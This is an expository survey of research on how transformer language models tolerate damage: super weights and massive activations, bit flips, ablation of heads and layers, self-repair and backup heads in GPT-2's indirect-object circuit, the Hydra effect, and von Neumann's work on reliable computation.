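LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) found one channel that stays extremely active at every token through the first half of the model's layers. When they removed it, accuracy on a small set of GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 83% to 0%, and the model repeated single words such as "buy". Removing the strongest channel of Llama-3.1-8B, which has nearly the same architecture, lowered accuracy by only 4 points.

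The comparison does not show that Llama-3.1-8B can lose any channel without harm. Conzelmann and colleagues appear to have ranked channels by their average magnitude across tokens, and a channel that is enormous only at the first token can rank low on that measure. As with the largest weights, a harmless removal may only mean that the critical channel was not among those removed.

LLaDA also tolerates widespread small errors unusually well. Compressing the weights to 3 bits each lowered LLaDA's GSM8K score by 1.8 points and Llama-3.1-8B's by 64.7 points. Apart from the dominant channel, activations in LLaDA's early layers are highly redundant, so small errors in many weights do little harm as long as that channel is intact. How well a model tolerates compression is therefore a poor guide to whether it has a single point of failure.

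### Do networks need massive activations?

If massive activations are a side effect of the architecture, a different design should eliminate them. Vemula (2026) tested one version of this idea in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. The residual stream holds both intermediate work and the representation that determines the output, and massive activations might keep something stable in a space that every layer writes to. Vemula split the residual stream into a scratch stream, which layers can overwrite, and a protected stream, which they can only add to and which alone determines the output.

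The outlier reappeared in the protected stream in models with 160 million and 290 million parameters. In the larger model, the strongest channel was 7.0 times the median, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model, but it was more concentrated on the first token. Penalising the model for writing to the protected stream made the outlier more persistent. Vemula takes this as evidence that massive activations serve a function.

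The evidence is limited, since Vemula trained one model per configuration and measured the outlier's size and position without testing whether the model needed it. Another model, which normalised its queries and keys, predicted text about as well as the others, although its strongest channel was only 6.8 times the median and was not concentrated on the first token.

Other designs eliminate massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every head had an extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. It had no massive activations and performed as well as the standard model. I think heads need some way to add a constant or to add nothing, but it does not have to depend on a few values in the residual stream.

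*Superweight Surgery*, a forum post, describes a repair experiment on OLMo-1B that supports the same conclusion. The experiment involved deleting the super weight and training a small patch to a single row of weights. The patch recovered about 93% of the lost performance by spreading the deleted weight's function across many other weights rather than relearning the original.

### Random faults and particular ones

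A model's knowledge of any one topic is largely spread over many components, which supports the idea that networks are naturally fault tolerant. But attention heads in many layers rely on the same constant vector at the first token, and much of that vector can depend on a single weight.

Random tests will almost never reveal such a weight. Sun, Coalson and colleagues injected over 13 million faults. If all of these had hit random weights in a single model with 7 billion weights, the chance of hitting a particular one would have been only about 0.2%. The small average losses they found therefore don't rule out super weights.

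Random faults occasionally hit a critical part of a network. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials of random bit flips in OPT-125M, a small model. Perplexity stayed near normal in most trials but exceeded 100 in 26 and reached 6,442 in the worst. Flipping certain single bits was enough to reproduce such a failure.

*SBFA* (2025) describes a deliberate search for such bits, which found single flips that reduce accuracy to almost zero. These flips occur in many layers and types of weight, whereas super weights are mostly in early down-projections. The difference probably arises because zeroing a weight can only remove what it contributes, while flipping a high exponent bit can make an ordinary weight so large that it overwhelms the other weights' contributions.

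Critical positions also carry over between related models. Yu and colleagues found super weights at the same coordinates in the original and instruction-tuned versions of a model. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026), bit flips chosen on language models cut the accuracy of image-and-text models built on them by at least half. Critical channels differ, however, between separate training runs. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) compared three runs of Pythia-410m that differed only in their random seed, and no channel was among the three largest in more than one run. Which channel becomes critical seems to depend on chance early in training.

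Massive activations may make a network more tolerant of small errors. At the first token of Llama-2 7B, normalisation divides an error in an ordinary channel by about 46 before it reaches the next layer's input. Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, found that massive activations and resistance to small, deliberately harmful changes in the input emerge together during training. In a small GPT model, 59.4% of predictions stayed the same under such an attack. That fell to 2.0% when they set the four largest activations to zero, but only to 57.3% when they zeroed four random ones. Zeroing the largest four also reduced accuracy on unaltered inputs from 63.5% to 26.0%, so part of the lost resistance may come from general damage to the model.

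## What happens when an attention head or a whole layer is removed?

Removing an attention head from GPT-2 small usually does far less harm than zeroing a super weight, even though a head has about 200,000 weights. The best-studied case is again the indirect object identification (IOI) task, where the model should answer "Mary" because "John" has already appeared twice. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out which of the model's 144 heads do this and what they contribute. Across 100,000 prompts, the intact model ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit margin of 3.56.

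### The heads that write the answer

Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 heads that finds the name by elimination. Some heads detect the repeated name, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) steer attention away from it, and the name movers copy the remaining name.

To find the name movers, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its value from a prompt containing three unrelated names, while all the other heads kept their original outputs. Any change in the logits therefore came from what that head itself wrote to the residual stream. The margin fell sharply for three heads in the late layers, which are the name movers. The researchers also passed the vectors of many different names through each head's weights. For the name movers, the input name was among the five tokens the result favoured most over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

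Replacing two other heads, called negative name movers, raised the margin. These heads also attend to a name, but they lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that they keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) classifies all five heads as Wang and colleagues did, using only the heads' weights. It also finds 31 previously unknown name-copying heads in the larger GPT-2 medium, which suggests that many heads may be able to copy names.

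### Removing the name movers

Wang and colleagues then ablated all three name movers at once, and to their surprise the margin fell by only 5%. When they repeated their search in the damaged model, they found other heads that now wrote the answer directly. They called the eight most influential of these "backup name movers".

In the intact model, only four of these eight heads behave much like name movers. Two others attend equally to both names and copy both, and the remaining two mostly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

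In 2026, Gong and colleagues measured the effect again by setting the outputs of the three name movers to zero, which lowered the margin by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. This percentage is not directly comparable with the one from Wang and colleagues, who replaced the outputs with averages and used more varied sentences. Removing the name movers together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The ratio would be 1 if every head contributed a fixed share, and a higher ratio is what one would expect from an OR gate.

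The backups do not switch on suddenly when the name movers fail. Gong and colleagues also reduced the name movers' outputs in steps:

| Reduction in the name movers' outputs | Margin | Size of the backups' outputs, relative to the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.58 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 2.50 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1.08 |
| 75% | 2.40 | 1.11 |
| 100% | 2.36 | 1.15 |

The backups' outputs grew steadily, and each further reduction cost slightly less than the one before.

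Other parts of the circuit are harder to replace. Removing the S-inhibition heads lowered the margin by 1.31, and removing the induction heads, which help to detect the repeated name, lowered it by 1.34. Removing three random heads raised it by 0.15 on average. The S-inhibition and induction losses are each more than four times the loss from removing the name movers, even though the name movers write the answer and have the most visible effect on the output. This is probably because the backups can copy a name but still depend on the earlier heads for information about which name to avoid.

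The known circuit also leaves out parts that matter after damage. With all other heads ablated, its 26 heads produce 87% of the full model's margin. Wang and colleagues then searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. The two margins differed by as much as 3.09, nearly all of the original margin of 3.56.

### Direct and total effect

To calculate how much damage a network has repaired, one has to know how much there would have been without the repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, do this by comparing two quantities:

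- The **total effect** of an ablation is the change in the output when all later components recompute their own outputs from the damaged residual stream. An ordinary ablation experiment measures this.
- The **direct effect** is the change in the output when every other component keeps the value it had in the intact run, so that only the ablated component's own contribution goes missing.

The direct effect is easy to calculate because the final residual stream is a sum of everything the components have added. If the final normalisation divides the stream by *σ*, the margin is

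margin = (1/*σ*) × the sum over components *c* of [ *o*_c · (*u*_right − *u*_wrong) ]

Here *o*_c is the output of component *c*, and *u*_right and *u*_wrong are the unembedding vectors of the two names. (The formula leaves out the fixed scaling that normalisation applies to each channel.) Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution. Setting a component to zero removes its term, and if the other terms stay the same, the margin falls by exactly that amount. If it falls by less, the other terms must have changed to make up the difference. Counting both effects as losses,

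self-repair = direct effect − total effect

Gong and colleagues' measurements supply the numbers for the IOI task. The row for the rest of the model follows by subtraction.

| Source of the margin | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 | −2.519 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 | +1.113 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 | +1.165 |
| Rest of the model, including MLPs | 0.261 | 0.218 | −0.043 |
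| Total margin | 2.574 | 2.290 | −0.284 |

The direct effect is 2.519 and the total effect is 0.284, so self-repair offsets 2.235, or 89%, of the direct effect. Before the ablation, the margin of 2.574 makes the right name about 13 times as probable as the wrong one. After the ablation, it is still about 10 times as probable. Without self-repair, the margin would have been 0.055 and the two names almost equally likely.

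Gong and colleagues attribute the compensation to the eight backup heads, but in these figures the backups supply only half of it. The other half comes from the remaining 133 heads, whose combined contribution changed from opposing the right answer to supporting it. These include the two negative name movers, so some of the change may be weaker opposition rather than new support. Each column uses its own run's normalisation, so the changes also include any rescaling of the whole stream.

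The backups' response affects the result. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact model, the margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. That is only about half of the 1.113 that the backups had added, perhaps because other heads adjust when the backups cannot.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family, and a different task, recalling facts. They used 1,209 prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole layer at a time at the last token, replacing its output with values from 15 other prompts. They measured the logit of the intact model's top token, relative to the average logit.

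McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation removes the layer's own contribution and also gives later layers a wrong input. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They call this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one.

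Late MLPs also reduced the measured damage. In the intact model, they lower the logit of the top token, but they lower it less when an ablation weakens the attention layers' support for that token.

By the formula above, this counts as self-repair even though nothing has replaced the missing layer's contribution. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to a logit, and a later MLP always cancels half of whatever that layer adds. The logit is 1 in the intact model and 0 in the ablated model. The direct effect is 2 and the total effect is 1, so half of the damage appears to have been repaired, even though the model has lost the layer's entire net contribution to the logit.

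Compensation was strongest for attention layers in the middle of the network, where the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The later attention layers contributed more when the ablated layer was early, and the MLPs contributed more when it was late. When layer 23 of 32 was ablated, nearly all of the response came from the MLPs.

Compensation was also most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit to the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the size of the response. This figure doesn't measure how much of the damage the response repaired.

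Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they matter mainly through what later layers compute from their outputs. For the last few layers, only the direct effect was substantial, because hardly any layers came after them to respond to the removal.

It is not obvious why models self-repair. Wang and colleagues suspected dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero, which makes the network learn to work without some of its parts. But Chinchilla also self-repairs, and DeepMind trained it without dropout or random layer skipping. McGrath and colleagues consider the dropout hypothesis disproved, though their result shows only that dropout is not necessary for self-repair. It could still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues also point out that a model never loses a layer in normal use, so using parameters to compensate for such a loss seems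 wasteful.

### Deleting and swapping whole layers

The largest part that researchers commonly remove is a whole layer, or block, including its attention heads and MLP. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with between 124 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one experiment they deleted each layer in turn, so that the residual stream passed straight to the next layer. In another they swapped two neighbouring layers. They did not retrain the models, and they counted how often the most probable next token stayed the same as in the intact model.

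The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions, except after some changes to the first and last layers. Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, was catastrophic in every model. The damaged models spread their probability over a great many tokens instead of repeating the same one. Swapping the last two layers was similarly catastrophic in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions.

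Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding. Later layers normally receive vectors that the first layer has already processed, so removing it gives them inputs unlike any in training. Wang and colleagues saw something similar on the IOI task. GPT-2 small still performed well after they ablated any single MLP except the first, but it could no longer do the task when they ablated all the later MLPs together.

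Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one, and the residual stream helps to explain why. If two neighbouring layers add *f* and *g* to the stream, the intact and altered networks compute:

- Intact: *x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x* + *f*(*x*))
- First layer deleted: *x* + *g*(*x*)
- Layers swapped: *x* + *g*(*x*) + *f*(*x* + *g*(*x*))

Deleting a layer removes all of *f*(*x*). Swapping two layers keeps both contributions, but each layer computes its own from a slightly wrong input. Suppose each layer adds a vector a tenth as long as the stream, and a change in a layer's input changes its output by a tenth as much. Deletion then causes an error of about 10% of the stream's length, while a swap causes at most 2%.

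*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) recounts that Veit and colleagues deleted layers from image-recognition networks in 2016. Networks with residual connections were robust to this, even without training that randomly skipped layers, but networks without residual connections were not. The first layer was exceptionally important in the image networks. When the 2023 paper repeated the test in transformers, only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity.

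The explanation from the image networks is that a residual network behaves like a collection of many shallower ones. If two layers are linear maps *A* and *B*, the output is

(*I* + *B*)(*I* + *A*)*x* = *x* + *Ax* + *Bx* + *BAx*

If a residual network has two linear layers, *A* followed by *B*, its output for an input *x* is *x* + *Ax* + *Bx* + *BAx*, with one term for each path from input to output. Deleting *A* leaves two of these paths, *x* + *Bx*, unchanged. Without residual connections, *BAx* is the only path, and deleting either layer breaks it. A residual network with 32 layers has 2³² paths. Deleting one layer removes half of them, but only 1 in 32 of the paths that pass through exactly one layer and 1 in 16 of those that pass through exactly two. Veit and colleagues found that short paths matter most. Real layers are not linear, so this decomposition is only approximate.

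Lad and colleagues propose that layers at different depths do different work. Early layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names, and the next layers build up features of the text. From about the middle of the network, many neurons raise the probability of particular next tokens, and these overlapping contributions may explain why the model can tolerate losing one layer. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of particular tokens become much more common. They may be related to the late MLPs in the Chinchilla model that suppress the top token, although neither team tested this. Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between these stages are approximate and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

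Repeating layers can even help. When Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice in the later half of a model, its predictions became more confident. Repeating layers at about 80% to 90% of the network's depth also improved its benchmark scores.

This tolerance to deletion may not hold for every model. In models with a super weight, the layer that contains it should be indispensable, even if it is not the first, because deleting the layer also removes the weight.

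On every task that Lad and colleagues tested, changing the first or last layers had severe effects, while changing the middle ones had mild effects. The tasks were choosing the likeliest continuation of a passage, answering school science questions, and predicting a passage's last word, none of which requires a long answer. Even if 95% of top predictions stay the same and the changes are independent, the chance that 20 tokens in a row are unaffected is only 36%, and for 100 tokens it is 0.6%.

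Many of the changed tokens may be harmless, such as one synonym in place of another. But a missing layer, like a faulty weight, disturbs every token, so the model should fail at long calculations or writing computer programs sooner than at multiple-choice questions.

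## Is self-repair a backup system or a side effect?

Later components may offset part of the damage from an ablation for several reasons. A later head may act as a backup and do the ablated component's job. A later component may have been cancelling some of the ablated component's output, and now has less to cancel. Or the final normalisation may rescale what is left. Only the first of these protects the network against the loss.

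### Self-repair on ordinary text

Earlier studies found self-repair in GPT-2 small and the Hydra effect in Chinchilla using narrow sets of prompts, about names in the first case and facts in the second. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text. They resample-ablated one attention head at a time in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset, and ran similar tests on GPT-2, Llama-7B and other Pythia models. For each token, they measured self-repair as the difference between the head's direct effect and the drop in the correct token's logit.

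Many heads in the later layers showed some repair on average, but it was rarely complete. For the same head, the amount repaired ranged across tokens from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed, in which case the model did better without the head. For some heads, the size of the contribution did not predict the effect of the ablation. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation, and identified two mechanisms that each produce part of it.

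### Repair by normalisation

In the Pythia models, the attention heads and the MLP of a block work in parallel, so nothing comes after a head in the last block except the final normalisation and the unembedding. Yet the models repaired some of these heads too. If *S* is the number by which normalisation divides the stream in the intact run and *S′* the number after the ablation, then

change in logit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × logit + (*S*/*S′*) × change in direct effect

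A head's output tends to point in the same direction as the rest of the stream, especially when many components promote the same next token. Removing that output therefore shortens the stream, which makes the divisor *S′* smaller than *S* and everything that remains larger. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most, the divisor shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

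Suppose the right token has a logit of 12, the head contributes 0.5 to it, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. Removing the head then lowers the logit by 0.27 instead of 0.5, so normalisation seems to have repaired almost half of the damage. But normalisation also enlarges the logits of other tokens. If the nearest rival has a logit of 10 and the head does not affect it, the margin falls by 0.47, from 2 to 1.53, so by this measure there was hardly any repair.

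Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They call this figure directional, and it covers only the 2% of tokens where each head contributes most. They also capped each token's share between 0 and 100%, because extreme values otherwise dominated the average. The 30% could therefore partly reflect an uneven split, where the effect of normalisation exceeds the head's entire contribution on 30% of those tokens and is small on the rest.

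### Neurons that stop erasing

In Chinchilla, late MLPs cancelled part of what the attention layers added to a logit. They cancelled less after an ablation. This counts as self-repair, although nothing replaces the lost contribution. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and trace much of it to a few neurons at a time.

In Llama-7B, the final MLP layer has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the layer before it, one neuron alone offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, the neuron that compensated most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit before the ablation and lowered it less afterward, even though the MLP layer as a whole usually raised it.

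The neurons involved in repair varied with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens where repair was largest, which is hard to reconcile with a dedicated set of repair neurons. A few strong neurons don't fully explain the repair either. Roughly 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly changed after an ablation, and the many small changes in the other 40% largely cancelled each other.

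### Iterative inference

Neither mechanism explains why a head starts doing another head's job. Rushing and Nanda suggest the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream by reducing its remaining error. In their account, an early component writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first head able to do the task does it and writes a second signal that it is done, which keeps later heads from repeating it. If an ablation removes that head, the first signal is still in the stream, and the next capable head does the task.

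This would produce backups without any training for component failure. Some evidence supports it:

- On general text, the "backup" name movers of GPT-2 small sometimes copy names in the intact model, so they are not purely spares.
- When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the main name movers normally receive, they began copying names.
- One head in GPT-2 medium contributes less when its own output is added to its input, and the reduction grows with the amount added. This is what a "task done" signal would do.

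Other heads strengthen their contribution when they receive their own output. The hypothesis also does not fit every task. Rushing and Nanda report, only anecdotally, that previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to be repaired. This is consistent with the large losses from removing induction or S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. Tasks that require several heads in sequence may be too demanding for later layers to repeat.

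### Looking for components that grow in importance

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues published in July 2026, scores each component by how much its importance grows once a known main set *S*, such as the three name movers, is gone. For a component *u* outside *S*, the score is

score(*u*) = *E*(effect of ablating *u* when *S* is already ablated) − *E*(effect of ablating *u* in the intact model)

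The "effect" is the list of changes in all the logits, and *E* measures its size. If the ablation changes the logit of token *i* by *v*_i, and the intact model gives that token probability *p*_i, then

*E* = average over prompts of Σ *p*_i (*v*_i − *v̄*)², where *v̄* = Σ *p*_i *v*_i

This is the variance of the logit changes, weighted by probability. A shift that is the same for every token does not affect it, just as it would not affect the output, and tokens the model would almost never choose get little weight. Subtracting the effect in the intact model removes the importance *u* already had.

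The subtraction matters because a backup can be invisible while the main set works. In a simplified version of the proof by Gong and colleagues, the answer signal is

*q* + (1 − *q*) *b*

where *q* is 1 if the main set works and 0 if it does not, and *b* is 1 unless someone ablates the backup. With *q* = 1, the signal is 1 whatever *b* is. Ablating the backup changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to *b* is 1 − *q* = 0, exactly as for a component that has nothing to do with the task. With *q* = 0, the signal equals *b*, and ablating the backup destroys it. The score is then positive for the backup and zero for the irrelevant component.

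On the indirect-object task, the method ranked a known backup above another head 94.1% of the time, a ROC-AUC of 0.941 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The best score based on the intact model alone reached 0.665. Measuring each head's effect after removing the name movers, without the subtraction, gave 0.758, so most of the improvement came from comparing the two states. Still, only four of the method's top eight heads were known backups.

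Gong and colleagues tested whether any comparable damage would make the same backup heads more important. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth and in how much their removal damaged the margin and changed the output. When they removed these sets instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to about 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups gain importance when the name movers fail, but not after similarly severe damage elsewhere.

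Normalisation does not explain the result either. Holding its divisors at their values from the intact run raised the ROC-AUC to 0.983, and the backups kept 81% of their growth in importance. The average score of the other, irrelevant heads fell below zero because rescaling no longer inflated it.

Real backups are easier to detect than the perfectly dormant one in the proof. In the intact model, Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output size varied with that of the name movers across prompts. This ranking had a ROC-AUC of 0.93, almost as high as conditional co-ablation's. A head's relation to other heads can identify it as a backup even when its individual scores do not.

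Evidence from other settings is weaker, because researchers have labelled backups only in this one circuit. Gong and colleagues therefore measured repair directly. After an ablation, they held each head at the output it had before the ablation and recorded how much further performance fell. The score correlated positively with measured repair in eleven of twelve tests, which covered four kinds of main set, all in GPT-2 small, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

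### Every ablation as a dose

In a paper published in October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argue that a later component always responds to an earlier one with a fixed strength, and that ablating the earlier one reveals this response without activating anything. An ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states, so they varied the strength of the disturbance.

The study tested four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, mainly on judging statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the asserted fact. In each model, the study found a "core" of one or two MLP neurons. Replacing the core's values with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

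They then set the core neuron to various values *v* and expressed each as a dose:

*λ* = 2(*m* − *v*) / *Δ*

Here *m* is the midpoint between the neuron's values on the two statements, and *Δ* is its value on the partner statement minus its value on the present one. A dose of 1 leaves the model intact. At 0, the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false, and at −1 it has the value it would have for the opposite verdict.

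Ordinary ablations also have a position on this axis, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to 2 gives a dose of 0 on both, while setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. Zero ablation would then push the model towards "false" more strongly than either natural value does, damaging the correct verdict on the true statement and reinforcing it on the false one.

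The contribution of a later component at each dose approximately follows a straight line:

contribution = own + gain × *λ*

Ahmad and colleagues measure the later component's contribution by replacing its value with the one it has on the partner statement when the partner's core is disturbed in the mirror-image way. They then record how much of the margin disappears. "Own" is what the component contributes from sources other than the core, and the gain is its response to the core. They call a component with a negative gain a counterweight and one with a positive gain a relay.

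One counterweight is a neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B that promotes the word "false". Its fitted line has an own part of −0.393 and a gain of −0.398:

| Dose | Contribution on the line | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 (opposite verdict) | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| −3 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| −5 | 1.60 | 1.62 |
| −7 | 2.39 | 1.59 |

In the intact model, this neuron lowers the margin for the right verdict by about 0.8. At a dose of 0, where the core carries no information about the verdict, the line gives a contribution of −0.39, so the neuron lowers the margin by only half as much. The difference of 0.4 would appear as self-repair in an ablation experiment. At doses beyond −1, where the core's values are more extreme than natural ones, the contribution first rises faster than the line and then levels off.

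Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later components, mostly single neurons, whose output weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". Of these, 68 had a gain reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. This proportion depends on how they chose the components, so it is weak evidence about the network as a whole. The counterweights they studied most closely also responded in the base models, so instruction tuning did not create them.

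The lines, fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, explained 65% of the variance in contributions later measured at ½ and −½ in Mistral, and 80% to 91% in the other models. These doses lie between the fitted ones, so any smooth curve would do reasonably well, and a quadratic curve had less than a sixth of the line's squared error. The response is therefore gradual and roughly straight, but the data don't favor a straight line over other smooth curves. Any switch that turned on at some dose would have to do so very gradually.

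Later components also tended to respond more strongly where their input weights lined up with the core's output weights, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. But this alignment predicted a component's contribution in the intact model about as well, and it did not predict whether the gain was positive or negative.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change in the counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues checked, one in each of three models. This is compatible with Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30%, because deleting a value usually shortens the residual stream, whereas swapping it for its opposite need not. Ahmad and colleagues say that their check does not carry over to deletions. Rescaling also can't explain why the Mistral neuron switched from opposition to support, because it multiplies every contribution by a positive number.

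They repeated the experiment on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, gradually replacing the outputs of two name movers with their values on a prompt with the names exchanged. Of the ten known heads in later layers that could respond, seven responded linearly, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest was head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7), a negative name mover with a gain of −0.89. The five linear responders labelled as backups had a combined gain of only −0.31. This fits the finding that about half of the repair after removing the name movers came from heads outside the known backups.

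The other negative name mover, head 11.10, initially departed from the line, its contribution falling and then rising. It receives the name movers' signal largely through head 10.7. When Ahmad and colleagues also controlled head 10.7, head 11.10's response became almost straight. Compensating components can evidently compensate for one another, which may partly explain why self-repair on ordinary text looks so noisy.

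This is the account's only test outside true-or-false verdicts, and both tasks involve a single token of output. The account also has trouble explaining combined disturbances. In the three models with two core neurons, disturbing both at a low dose changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate changes. With two independent fixed gains, the combined change would equal that sum.

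### Do the two accounts conflict?

Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups that an ablation activates, while Ahmad and colleagues describe an opposition that was always there. Much of the evidence fits both descriptions. An ablation does not change any weights, so even a backup must respond through connections that already existed. A component that follows a fixed rule can still be a backup, just as a heater on a thermostat backs up the sun by giving less heat when it shines and more when it doesn't.

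Measurements of gradual damage do not show which account is right either. As Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' outputs in steps of 25%, the further loss from ablating a backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. The rise was nearly linear, as extending the first step in a straight line predicts 0.107 at complete removal. The backups also contributed to the margin in the intact model, so they were already active. Both findings favour a response that is always present over one that switches on suddenly, but they do not show that the backups were opposing anything.

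The more useful distinction is between components that stop doing harm and components that do the missing work, and a negative gain is compatible with either. In this example, the main component contributes 1 when it works and 0 when it does not:

| | Network with an eraser | Network with a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Own part and gain of the later component | 0 and −0.7 | 1 and −0.7 |
| Its contribution before the loss | −0.7 | 0.3 |
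| Its contribution after the loss | 0 | 1 |
| Measured self-repair | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Total signal, before and after | 0.3, then 0 | 1.3, then 1 |
| Effect of ablating the later component | Shrinks from 0.7 to 0 | Grows from 0.3 to 1 |

Both networks lose 0.3 and show the same self-repair, but the network with the eraser has no signal left. Conditional co-ablation would distinguish them because it gives the backup a positive score and the eraser a negative one.

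By this standard, the two papers mostly describe different components. The counterweight that Ahmad and colleagues feature in each of the four models behaves like an eraser. Its own part and its gain are both negative, so it still opposes the right verdict when the core's signal is gone. The eight backups in GPT-2 small do behave like backups, since together they roughly tripled their support for the right name, though head 10.7 in the same circuit is closer to an eraser. Ahmad and colleagues claim that backup in this circuit is merely the release of an existing coupling. They may be right about the mechanism, but the backups' contribution is still real.

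The evidence overlaps only in the later heads of GPT-2 small, where the results for head 10.6 differ. Gong and colleagues found that the head's direct contribution tripled, from 0.07 to 0.21, after they deleted the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues measured a gain of −0.012, too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the difference may come from the measures, since Gong's counts only what the head writes to the output and Ahmad's includes its effects through later components. The interventions also differ, because Ahmad's swap makes the name movers write another name, while Gong's deletion stops them from writing any. A head that responds to a missing answer, as the iterative inference hypothesis predicts, could respond to the deletion but not to the swap.

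An experiment could separate the accounts by applying both interventions to the same heads, with normalisation held fixed. Researchers would reduce the name movers' outputs to zero in small steps, and in a second series swap the names in equally small steps. For each backup head, they would fit a line to its responses to the mildest disturbances and extend it to complete removal. If self-repair is only a standing response, each head should end up near its own line. A head that stayed flat and then rose steeply would be a component that switches on in response to damage. The existing averages over eight heads can't settle this, because eight heads that switched on at different points would also produce a nearly straight average.

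## Why would a network need to correct its own errors?

Self-repair compensates for the loss of particular components, whereas error correction would remove errors whatever their source. There is an old argument that any long computation on imperfect parts needs error correction. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) considered machines whose parts each give a wrong output with some small probability *p*.

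One of his examples is a one-bit memory that has to renew its content every cycle. If it starts out right, the probability that it is still right after *s* cycles is

1/2 + 1/2 × (1 − 2*p*)^s

If *p* is 0.5%, this probability is 68% after 100 cycles and 50.002% after 1,000, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Errors also build up in long calculations. If a part has three inputs and each is wrong with probability *η*, the probability that its output is wrong can be as high as *p* + 3*η*, so the bound more than triples at every step. Gács (1986) concludes that information stored anywhere in such a machine decays, so the machine must actively maintain it.

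### Voting and restoring

Von Neumann's simplest remedy is to run three copies of a calculation and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability *η*, independently of the others, at least two are wrong with probability 3*η*² − 2*η*³. The part that takes the vote can fail too, so the result is wrong with probability

*η*′ = *p* + (1 − 2*p*)(3*η*² − 2*η*³)

With *p* = 1%, one vote reduces an error probability of 10% to 3.7%, and a vote among three such results reduces it to 1.4%. More votes bring it close to 1% but never below, because the part that takes the final vote can also fail.

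Voting helps only if *p* is below 1/6. Above that limit, each vote moves the error probability towards 50%. According to *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007), later work proved that 1/6 is the exact limit for formulas (circuits in which each gate's output feeds only one other gate) made of three-input gates. The general equation for the limit gives 23% for five-input gates. For arbitrary circuits of three-input gates, *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (2025) cites a proof that reliable computation is impossible above about 21%.

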